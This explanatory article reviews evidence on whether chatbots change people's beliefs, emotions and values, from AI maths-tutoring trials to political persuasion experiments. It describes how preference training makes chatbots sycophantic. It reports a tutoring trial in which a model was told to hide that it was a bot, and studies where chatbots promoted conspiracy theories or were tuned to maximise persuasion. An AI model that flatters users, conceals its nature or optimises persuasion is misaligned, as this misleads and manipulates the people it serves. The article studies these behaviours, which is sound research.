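# Can AI make people love mathematics? Evidence on how chatbots change beliefs, emotions and values

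## What it means to change what someone believes, feels or values

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. Many people now use chatbots as tutors, advisers and companions, and researchers in education, psychology and political science have begun to test whether these conversations change what users believe, feel and care about.

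Suppose a thirteen-year-old who dislikes mathematics talks to a chatbot tutor every day, and a year later she says she loves the subject. We can't tell from this what changed, or whether the chatbot changed it. She also had a new teacher that year, and she was a year older, either of which could also explain the change.

### What could have changed

The pupil may have a new belief, such as that mathematics is useful, which is a claim about the world that could be true or false. Her attitude, meaning how favourably she judges a particular thing, may have changed, so that she likes a lesson she would have hated last year. Her emotions may have changed too, and she may no longer feel anxious when the teacher hands out a test. She may have acquired a value, which is a lasting principle or concern that guides her judgement across many situations. Caring about proof could be one, because someone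 who cares about proof wants reasons in everyday conversation as well as in geometry. Her behaviour may also have changed if she now does problems that nobody set her.

A change in what someone believes, feels or values doesn't guarantee a change in the others, or in what they do. Plenty of adults believe mathematics is useful but would rather avoid it. A pupil may do extra problems every night because she is anxious. Even attitude towards mathematics has parts that can change separately. *Latent mathematics attitude profiles among eighth-grade students* lists self-confidence, enjoyment, motivation and the sense that the subject matters among them. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on talking avatars and green behaviour, warns against treating effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable. Similarly, a chatbot that improves pupils' opinion of algebra may not get them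 to practise it.

Some of these changes also last longer than others. Schukajlow, Rakoczy and Pekrun (2023), in *Emotions and motivation in mathematics education*, describe an influential scheme from the early 1990s that treated beliefs as the most stable and least intense of a learner's responses, emotions as the least stable and most intense, and attitudes as something in between. The scheme largely ignored lasting emotional dispositions, such as a pupil's tendency to feel anxious whenever she does mathematics, as distinct from the anxiety she feels on a particular morning. Interest can also be momentary or lasting. Situational interest is attention and enjoyment prompted by the current activity, and it may fade when the activity ends. Individual interest is a lasting inclination to return to a subject by choice. It is the nearest thing to a love of mathematics that researchers measure,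 and psychologists have a theory of how situational interest can grow into it.

Feelings also differ in what they are about. Schukajlow and colleagues point out that a pupil may enjoy mathematics as a whole, geometry, or one puzzle. A pupil with a chatbot tutor may also enjoy the chatbot. A girl who looks forward to her evening chat with a patient, funny tutor might tell a researcher that she enjoys mathematics when she really means the chat. Taking the tutor away and watching what she does next would be a fairly good check.

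Questionnaires blur these distinctions. Schukajlow and colleagues note that researchers have used agreement with the sentence "I enjoy doing mathematics" to measure enjoyment, interest, how much pupils value the subject, motivation and general attitude. One study can therefore report an effect on "interest" and another an effect on "attitude" when pupils in both responded to the same sentence, so it helps to check the wording of the questions.

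### How a chatbot comes to push in one direction

Pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, produces a model that can continue almost any text, from a geometry lesson to a stream of insults. Developers then use post-training to shape how the model behaves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good responses. Preference training comes next, and the model learns from pairs of responses to the same request, where people have marked the one they prefer.

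The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices, so that it gives a higher score to whichever response a person would probably pick. They then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal outcome as a formula, which in words comes to this:

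new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards reward. In an example with invented numbers, the pupil types that she just isn't a maths person, and the model has two possible replies, equally likely at first. One agrees and comforts her, and the other gently disputes what she said. If people choose the comforting reply 73 times in 100, the standard method of turning choices into scores makes its reward 1 point higher. With β at 1, training raises the comforting reply's probability from 50% to 73%, which matches how often people chose it. With β at 2, the probability rises to 88%, which is higher than the rate at which people chose it.

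The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise without anyone intending it. OpenAI described a case after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

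Rewarding approval probably doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. By the end of fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evidence on models straight out of pre-training is mixed. One group found sycophancy in them, but a later check on OpenAI's base models did not.

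These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. According to the formula of Shapira and colleagues, training a model with a reward raises sycophancy only where the reward favours agreement, and changes little where the model was already almost certain of its answer. They often found such rewards in their experiments. In the models that Yang and colleagues examined, most of the sycophancy seems to have come from the original training text and the example responses, before any reward was used. In both accounts, developers' choices about data and rewards give a chatbot a bias before the pupil types anything.

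Whoever runs the chatbot can then add an aim through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, explain that these instructions last for the whole conversation and take precedence over what the user types. A school might tell the chatbot to explain every step and try to leave pupils liking mathematics more than before, while a company that sells subscriptions might tell it to keep pupils talking. Both products could use the same model with the same friendly manner. Operators can also change the aim overnight, because a system prompt is only text. Neumann and colleagues give the example of xAI, which revised the instructions of its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025, adding and removing lines about political neutrality and viewpoint.

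Large AI developers have published rules about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor the people who use them can override the company's hard rules. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its model Claude, and end users.

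A chatbot may not follow an aim written into its system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they achieve, including reports of models that behaved unsafely despite explicit safety directives. So when researchers say they told a chatbot to be persuasive, it is worth checking whether they read its replies to see if it followed the instruction.

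A textbook gives every reader the same case for mathematics, whereas a chatbot can ask a pupil why she hates it, learn that a teacher once laughed at her answer, and respond to that. Her messages also influence the chatbot, because the model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far. If she begins by saying that she despairs of fractions, the next few replies will be about that, even if the school had planned something else.

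Persuasion is a neutral word for what the school is attempting. It means any deliberate attempt to change someone's mind, feelings or conduct through communication, whether fair or unfair. A teacher who proves that there are infinitely many primes, hoping the class will find the proof beautiful, is persuading them. Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person by the way it works, though people disagree about what makes it wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes hiddenness in its definition. A tutor that announces it will use a pupil's fear of falling behind to keep her practising is manipulating her under the first definition but, at least on a literal reading, not under the second.

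### How to read an experiment

Researchers can't observe how a pupil who used a chatbot would have changed without it, so they compare groups. They let chance decide which pupils get the chatbot and which go without it (the control group). This random assignment spreads other influences, such as new teachers, birthdays and prior dislike of fractions, about evenly between the groups. Any later difference between the groups is then due to the chatbot or to chance.

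How to interpret a difference between the groups depends on what the control group does instead. If its members get no help, a difference could mean that any extra help makes mathematics more pleasant. If they get a human tutor, the study compares chatbots with people. To isolate the effect of *trying* to make pupils love mathematics, researchers would give both groups the same chatbot and put that aim in only one group's system prompt.

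In good studies, researchers also file a preregistration, a public statement of what they will measure and how they will analyse it, before the data come in. A team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the chatbot has no effect. Without a preregistration, the team can report only the outcomes that seemed to show an effect and leave out the rest.

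The size of the effect also matters. In an imaginary trial, 100 pupils use a chatbot tutor for a term and 100 do not. At the end, all 200 rate the sentence "I enjoy doing mathematics" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Control group | Tutor group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pupils | 5 pupils |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 |

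The tutor group's average is 0.3 of a step higher. That would happen if thirty pupils had each moved up one step and the other seventy had stayed put. To compare this with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores usually spread. For the control group, take each pupil's distance from the average of 3, square it, average the squares and take the root:

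√[(10×4 + 20×1 + 40×0 + 20×1 + 10×4) / 100] = √1.2 ≈ 1.1

The effect is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27 SD.

Researchers can also express the same result for these two hundred pupils in percentage points. In the control group 30% of pupils agree with the sentence (a 4 or a 5), and in the tutor group 40% do, a difference of 10 percentage points. A press release might call this an increase of a third. If the researchers had converted the five answers to a scale from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by 7.5 points.

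The same change in answers can produce different effects in SDs, because the SD depends on how spread out the answers are. In a second school with milder opinions, where 60 pupils in the control group answer 3, 20 answer 2 and 20 answer 4, the SD is only 0.63, so the same rise of 0.3 of a step becomes 0.47 SD. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, found this problem in research on children's reading, where one extra word per minute equalled anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD depending on the study. They want researchers to report the raw change next to the standardised one.

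The imaginary tutor's effect of 0.27 SD is slightly better than small by one standard and large by another. Under an old rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these thresholds are too high for programmes in real schools. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the median effect on learning in randomised trials in high-income countries was 0.10 SD, and Kraft counts anything above 0.20 as large. But Kraft's cut-offs are for learning, and a pupil can probably change her answer to a question about enjoyment more easily than her grasp of algebra.

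Any such figure is also uncertain because of chance. With 100 pupils in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from almost nothing to 0.6 of a step, so a trial of that size could not show whether a tutor was useless or very good.

The timing of the questions also matters, because a pupil who has just enjoyed a session may give a positive answer that reflects situational interest at best. A delayed follow-up, which repeats the same questions weeks or months later, shows whether any change lasted. Researchers need to question the control group again too, since its members will also have changed.

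Much of the research on chatbots and persuasion consists of survey experiments. Researchers pay people to take part, assign them a task such as one conversation with a chatbot, and question them before and after. These experiments are quick and allow large samples and tight control over what the chatbot does. But the participants are being paid to be attentive, and some will guess what result the researchers hope for and answer accordingly.

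A field experiment randomly assigns people to groups during ordinary use or in a real institution, such as a school. Pupils there can get bored, ignore the chatbot or stop logging in, which makes the result more realistic but harder to analyse. If pupils who dislike the tutor drop out and researchers question only those who remain, the tutor will seem to have increased enjoyment even if it didn't. For the girl who came to love mathematics, the most informative study would be a field experiment that lasted the full year. Researchers would then take the chatbot away and, some months later, count the problems that pupils in both groups were doing without being asked.

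## Mathematics tutors and pupils' interest in the subject

The four-phase model, published in 2006 by the educational psychologists Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger, is the best-known theory of how situational interest can grow into individual interest. It describes what a pupil's interest looks like in each phase and what she needs from other people to reach the next. Most trials of AI tutors have measured how much pupils learn, but in a few, researchers have also asked about interest or enjoyment.

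### How a passing interest can become a lasting one

In the first phase, triggered situational interest, something catches the pupil's attention. Suppose a chatbot tells the thirteen-year-old who dislikes mathematics that in a class of 23, two pupils are more likely than not to share a birthday. She doesn't believe it and wants to check. She would never have looked for this puzzle herself, so in this phase she needs someone to show it to her. A surprise works well, and a game or a link to her own life can too.

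In the second phase, maintained situational interest, her attention lasts through a whole lesson or comes back in the next one. She collects birthdays from her class and her swimming club, and learns to multiply the chances that each new person's birthday differs from all the earlier ones. Surprise alone isn't enough to hold her interest this long. The task has to mean something to her, and she still depends on others to organise it. Hidi and Renninger mention project work, group work and one-to-one tutoring as ways to do this.

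In the third phase, emerging individual interest, the pupil starts to return to the subject by choice. She knows some probability, thinks it worth knowing, and asks her own questions, such as how big a class would have to be for three pupils to share a birthday. That question is much harder, and she may well give up on it unless someone encourages her. By the fourth phase, well-developed individual interest, she knows and cares enough to keep going through a frustrating proof. She still benefits from hard problems and from people to discuss them with.

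Hidi and Renninger argue that a pupil's interest can stall, slip back or disappear in any of these phases if the support stops. An AI tutor might therefore be excellent in the first phase but useless in the third. It might even hinder a pupil there, because if she is always given another puzzle, she has little reason to think up her own.

Pupils in the second and third phases might both say on a questionnaire that they enjoy mathematics, but they behave differently when nobody gives them any to do.

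### Where a tutor could act

A tutor can match problems to what a pupil can already manage. Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed a class of third-graders using Tok-Tok Math Expedition, a platform that chooses problems based on each child's earlier answers. One girl, Rachael, had changed schools and missed some of the groundwork. The platform gave her first-grade problems, which she kept getting right, and she worked up to third-grade ones. She told Lee that she now felt confident and could follow her teacher. A stronger pupil, Cameron, usually finished the worksheet in about five minutes and then sometimes waited twenty for the rest of the class. He liked having harder problems to move on to.

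Software can do this without holding a conversation. A chatbot can also ask a pupil how she got her answer and write a new problem on the spot about something she likes. The idea of using pupils' hobbies is older than chatbots. Lee cites 2019 work by Walkington and Bernacki, who fitted algebra problems to pupils' interests in an earlier kind of tutoring software.

A pupil's hobby is more useful in a mathematics problem when the mathematics explains something about the hobby. A chatbot could ask a girl who plays the guitar how many picks she has left if she starts with twelve and gives away five, but the guitar has nothing to do with the subtraction. It could instead ask her where the frets go. Each fret multiplies the length of the vibrating part of the string by the same factor, and twelve frets must halve it, so the factor is the twelfth root of ½, or about 0.944. This problem gives her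 a reason to care about roots. She may still come away more interested in guitars than in mathematics, and a trial would have to check which interest grew.

An AI tutor might also spare pupils embarrassment. A girl whose teacher once laughed at her answer may find it easier to be wrong in front of a screen. This is plausible, but one of the better-known trials could not have tested it, because pupils had no obvious way of knowing which sessions used AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. In some sessions, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages, and a human tutor approved or changed each one before the pupil saw it. In others, the human tutor wrote everything. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that tutors might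 use AI, but the chat window looked the same in both kinds of session, and the system prompt told LearnLM not to let pupils know it was a bot.

The best evidence on any of these routes concerns pupils' mistakes. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a practice program called NUMI on more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. For one class period in March 2026, all of them had the same kind of videos, exercises, instant feedback and worked solutions. The researchers randomly chose which pupils also had an AI tutor and, separately, which had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor named the likely misunderstanding and took her through the solution, asking a question at each step. Pupils without the tutor saw only the worked solution.

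Under the three-in-a-row rule, pupils without the tutor got their next answer right after 32% of mistakes, and the rate was 8.5 percentage points higher with the tutor. Pupils with the tutor also needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. The comparison isn't quite fair because the tutor also affected who made mistakes, and Oreopoulos and colleagues treat it as evidence about how the tutor works rather than as proof that it improves learning.

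It's hard to guess how the tutor affected pupils' feelings. It reduced runs of wrong answers, which are unpleasant, but it also slowed everyone down. After their first mistake, 62% of pupils without the tutor went on to get three answers right in a row during the exercise, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower among pupils who had it. Some pupils may have understood one problem better but come away thinking they had failed.

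Human tutors in the British trial worried about this. They changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, and in 44% of those cases they did so to adjust the pace and keep the pupil from getting exasperated. LearnLM was prompted to be Socratic, asking questions instead of explaining, and it often kept asking why an answer was right after the pupil had found it and wanted to leave. One tutor told the LearnLM Team that pupils "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". The questions may have helped pupils learn, in which case a tutor that aims only at learning could make them like mathematics less.

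### Whether learning more leads to liking it more

In the four-phase model, a pupil's knowledge and interest grow together, so a tutor that teaches well might eventually make pupils fonder of the subject. The evidence that AI tutors can teach mathematics is fairly good. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that is updated every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies of generative AI in mathematics, with 6,061 participants, and finds an average effect on performance of 0.52 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72). In the twelve studies that randomised individual learners, the average is 0.35 SD. Both effects are large by Kraft's standards.

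The effect varied a lot. It was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 SD where it replaced the teacher. Only three of the 37 studies included a delayed test. Strohmaier and colleagues also describe serious quality problems in the field. In April 2026 a journal's editors retracted Wang and Fan (2025), one of the most cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning, because of discrepancies in the analysis, so it is worth checking whether any large figure for ChatGPT's benefits in a summary comes from that paper. Strohmaier and colleagues dropped a 2026 paper by Dubey and colleagues, on AI personalisation, intrinsic motivation and performance, after learning that it used another group's data without proper acknowledgement.

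The NUMI trial found a much smaller effect than 0.52 SD, partly because both groups used good practice software, which made for a harder comparison. A week later, all the pupils took a short test without help. Among those who had worked under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of the AI group and 37.0% of the others correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised. If the tutor had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen (p = 0.065), which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor gave no detectable benefit on the test. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the gains modest, which seems right.

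In the British trial, pupils who had just worked with LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The advantage of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors has an uncertainty interval of −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no real difference. A teacher checked every message, so the result applies to a model under human supervision.

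A tutor can also make pupils seem better at mathematics than they are. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools, one group had unrestricted access to GPT-4, another had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. According to a summary by Oreopoulos and colleagues, pupils with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse than the group without AI in a later unaided exam. The version with hints avoided this harm but produced no clear gain. Pupils with unrestricted access might well have enjoyed mathematics for a few weeks, while the answers came easily, and then enjoyed it less after the exam.

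None of these results shows whether pupils came to like mathematics. Strohmaier and colleagues included only studies that measured mathematical performance, and they combined only those measurements. Their reference list includes papers on motivation, confidence and feelings, but the 0.52 SD doesn't measure any of these. In the NUMI trial, neither the main results nor the appendices include any measure of enjoyment, interest or anxiety. This is odd, because the designers clearly had pupils' feelings in mind. Their system prompt included a warning that some pupils might never be interested in the exercise and would need encouragement. A filter checked what pupils typed for frustration and swearing. After three wrong answers in a row, the tutor was instructed to say something warm or funny and to sound like a cool older sibling.

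The LearnLM Team say that interactive tutoring gave pupils an enjoyable experience. Their evidence is a survey that 27 of the 165 pupils answered, but the question they cite was about how helpful the support had been, and a pupil can find a tutor helpful without enjoying the session. Pupils who had tutoring rated it 3.9 out of 5 and those who had hints rated them 3.6, with wide, overlapping intervals.

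### What happened when researchers asked about interest

Lee studied a class of 23 third-graders who used the platform for one semester at a public elementary school serving poorer families. Lee measured their interest in mathematics three times, on a scale from 1 to 5, and tested them in mathematics four times.

| | Start | One month | Two months | End of semester (about four months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
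| Average interest (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.60 | not measured | 3.46 |
| Average test score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 57.3 | 79.5 | 73.3 |

Interest rose in the first month, then fell most of the way back. In Lee's statistical model, the initial rise was 0.23 of a step, or about 0.3 SD, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.032). By the end of the semester, the estimated gain over the start was 0.11 of a step, which chance could easily explain. Lee suggests that the platform's novelty and games triggered situational interest, which faded as the children got used to them. Users' enjoyment of friendly chatbots can also fade over a few weeks.

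One boy's account fits this explanation. Jake said he had solved many problems to finish quests and reach the next level, that it hadn't felt like studying, and that he liked mathematics lessons because he could play games. He might have given the top answer to a question about enjoying mathematics, but a lower one once he had finished the quests.

The children's interest rose before their test scores had changed much. Scores then jumped in the second month, but by the end of the semester interest was almost back where it began, even though the children were still much better at mathematics than at the start. This hints that becoming competent isn't enough to make children interested. The evidence is weak, though, because Lee didn't measure interest at two months, when scores peaked, and the four tests may not have been equally hard.

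Lee also concludes that the rise occurred mainly among children with middling or high interest, and that AI may strengthen an existing interest more than it creates a new one. The estimates don't really support this. In the first month, interest rose by nearly the same amount across the class, by an estimated 0.19 of a step at the lower end, 0.24 in the middle and 0.22 at the upper end. The figure for the lower end misses statistical significance because it is less precise, not because the rise was much smaller. The platform certainly didn't work for some children. David told Lee that he hated both computers and mathematics, and Emma forgot her password and couldn't log in, but two children are too few to establish a pattern.

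The larger difficulty is that the study had no control group. Every child used the platform, so we can't say how their interest would have changed without it. It might have risen in the first month anyway, because the class had a new topic or had settled in after the holidays. Or it might have fallen steadily all semester as the children got tired, in which case ending slightly above the start would be a success. The fading is also uncertain, because the interval for the final gain, −0.11 to +0.33 of a step, includes the whole of the first month's rise. The study covered one class with one teacher. Its platform is mostly games and adaptive exercises, so a chatbot that talks to pupils about mathematics could do better or worse.

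The randomised trials that measured enjoyment or interest were on subjects other than mathematics. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The students were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. Those with access rated their enjoyment 11% higher, and they scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, when nobody had AI.

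This is encouraging because it shows a chatbot can make studying more pleasant and more productive. But the students rated their enjoyment right after the task, so it was situational at best. They might also have enjoyed the task more because ChatGPT did some of their work. Some students had it explain things, and some had it write their essays. In the model Contractor and Reyes use to explain their results, both uses make the task more pleasant, but students learn less when they hand over the writing. If a pupil enjoys mathematics homework more because a chatbot does it, that doesn't bring her closer to loving mathematics.

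The other trial, *Interact More, Learn More?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, compared university students who had an AI tutor in an introductory marketing course with students who had ordinary teaching. The groups did not differ significantly in their interest in the course, confidence in their own ability or marks. Among students with the tutor, those who used it more did no better on any of these measures. This is the only randomised trial here that measured interest in a subject across a real course, so the result deserves some weight. How much depends on the number of students, which the abstract doesn't give, because a small trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect.

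None of these trials reports a result for mathematics anxiety, although a patient tutor that doesn't ridicule wrong answers might be better at reducing pupils' fear of mathematics than at making them love it.

### What a convincing test would need

A good trial would randomly assign pupils or classes to two versions of the same tutor, with only one instructed to make pupils love mathematics. A third group with ordinary lessons would show whether having a tutor affects pupils' interest in the subject.

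The follow-up should take place some months after the school stops using the tutor, and someone unconnected with the tutor should ask the questions. Asking separately about mathematics and the tutor would help to identify pupils who miss the chatbot but aren't interested in mathematics.

Then the researchers should watch what pupils do when they have a choice. Psychologists who study motivation often leave people alone with a puzzle and some other things to do, and time how long they spend on the puzzle. A school could give pupils an hour with mathematical puzzles, novels and drawing materials, offer no marks or prizes, and record what each pupil picks. It could also count how many pupils later join a mathematics club or choose more advanced courses. These choices are the closest a trial can get to observing the third phase of interest.

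Such a trial has to be large. For two equal groups, the usual calculation is:

pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| True effect | Pupils needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 64 |
| 0.3 SD | about 180 |
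| 0.2 SD | 400 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 |

It seems sensible to plan for an effect of 0.2 SD on interest, so a trial needs about 400 pupils per group. If a fifth of them will have moved school or be absent by the follow-up, the trial should start with 500 per group.

The study needs more pupils if the researchers randomise whole classes, which they may prefer because pupils in the same room share screens and talk. Classmates have the same teacher and tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil from a class adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere would. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in interest that lies between classes. With 25 pupils to a class and ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, so the 400 pupils in each group become 1,360, or about 54 classes.

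Measuring interest at the start lowers the required number of pupils again, because pupils' earlier answers predict their later ones. If the correlation between the two is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². In Lee's class r was about 0.78 over one semester, which would cut the number from 400 pupils to about 155 in a trial that randomised individuals. Over a longer trial the correlation would probably be weaker and the reduction smaller.

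Measuring free-choice behaviour requires more pupils. If 20% of the control group would pick the mathematical puzzles and the tutor raises this to 25%, detecting the difference requires about 1,100 pupils per group, before adjusting for pupils being grouped in classes.

By the same arithmetic, a study of 23 children can reliably detect only fairly large changes. When one group is compared with itself before and after, the smallest change that the study has a good chance of detecting is about 2.8/√n, measured in SDs of the change score (how much individual pupils' changes vary). For 23 pupils that is about 0.6, after a small correction for sample size. In Lee's class the SD of the change score was about 0.49 of a step, so the study could reliably detect only a change of about 0.3 of a step or more. The rise in the first month was 0.23. If that was the true size, Lee had little better than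 an even chance of detecting it, and another class of 23 could easily show no clear rise. In the British trial, only 27 pupils answered the survey. Even if they had been split equally between tutoring and hints, the trial could reliably have detected only differences of about 1.1 SD or more.

The NUMI trial, by contrast, was big enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD if its later test had included a single question about enjoying mathematics. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomised pupils individually, and just over 3,200 who had worked under the three-in-a-row rule took that test. About half of them had been given the AI tutor. The question would have measured the effect of only one class period, but a week later and with the tutor switched off.

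## Changing political opinions in one conversation

Few trials of AI tutors have measured whether pupils' attitudes changed, but studies of political persuasion have measured attitudes in tens of thousands of people. In an experiment that drew wide attention to the subject, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed that evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, over three rounds of messages, while a control group talked to it about something else. The conversation reduced belief by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Later trials have generally found reductions too, though often smaller ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and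 colleagues, 2026) tried the method within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, and belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points. The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance.

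### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A conspiracy theory is mainly a claim about what happened, whereas an opinion about taxes or immigration also depends on what a person values. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three survey experiments on how far chatbots can move political opinions and what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. The experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

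Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, was 9.4 points in the average condition. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more.

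To find out whether larger models are more persuasive, the researchers couldn't simply compare commercial chatbots, because companies also train them differently. They took open models of many sizes and gave them all the same training in conversation, using 100,000 examples. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute (the amount of calculation that goes into pre-training) added about 1.8 points. Across all the models in the study the figure was about 1.6, which gives this prediction:

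extra persuasion in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more compute)

By this formula, a model with a hundred times the compute of the best models of May 2025 should gain about 3.2 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by more than that, 3.5 points, in a direct comparison, although they were probably the same size. The difference came from changes OpenAI had made to the post-training, but nobody outside the company knows exactly what they were.

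To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models information about the participant in advance. In the simplest version, the model received the person's first rating and a short explanation of it. In more elaborate versions, the researchers also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model or to choose between its possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Chatbots without this information could still respond to whatever the participant typed, so the result suggests only that a profile adds little to what comes up in conversation.

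The researchers also randomly gave the chatbots one of eight prompts. The basic one said only "Be as persuasive as you can" and had an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt that told the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more. No other prompt did as well, and some did worse than the basic one. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Human campaigners have used both with some success, so the chatbots may have been bad at them.

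For post-training, the researchers first fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to persuasion. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, instead of how much people would like it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

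The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' effect of 7.3. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's largest gain from post-training was 51%. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. The results for small models are more worrying, because people can use them to build persuasive chatbots without a large company's permission or safeguards.

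### More claims and less accuracy

Because asking the model for facts persuaded people most, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

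These percentages describe differences between conditions, such as one model with one prompt, not between people. They also do not prove that claims cause persuasion. The researchers randomised the prompts and models, but a prompt that asks for evidence may change a chatbot's tone and structure as well as how many claims it makes.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, dealt with actual votes, including the 2024 American presidential election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is less than half the average effect in the *Science* study, perhaps because the chatbot could tell Americans little about either candidate that they didn't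 already know.

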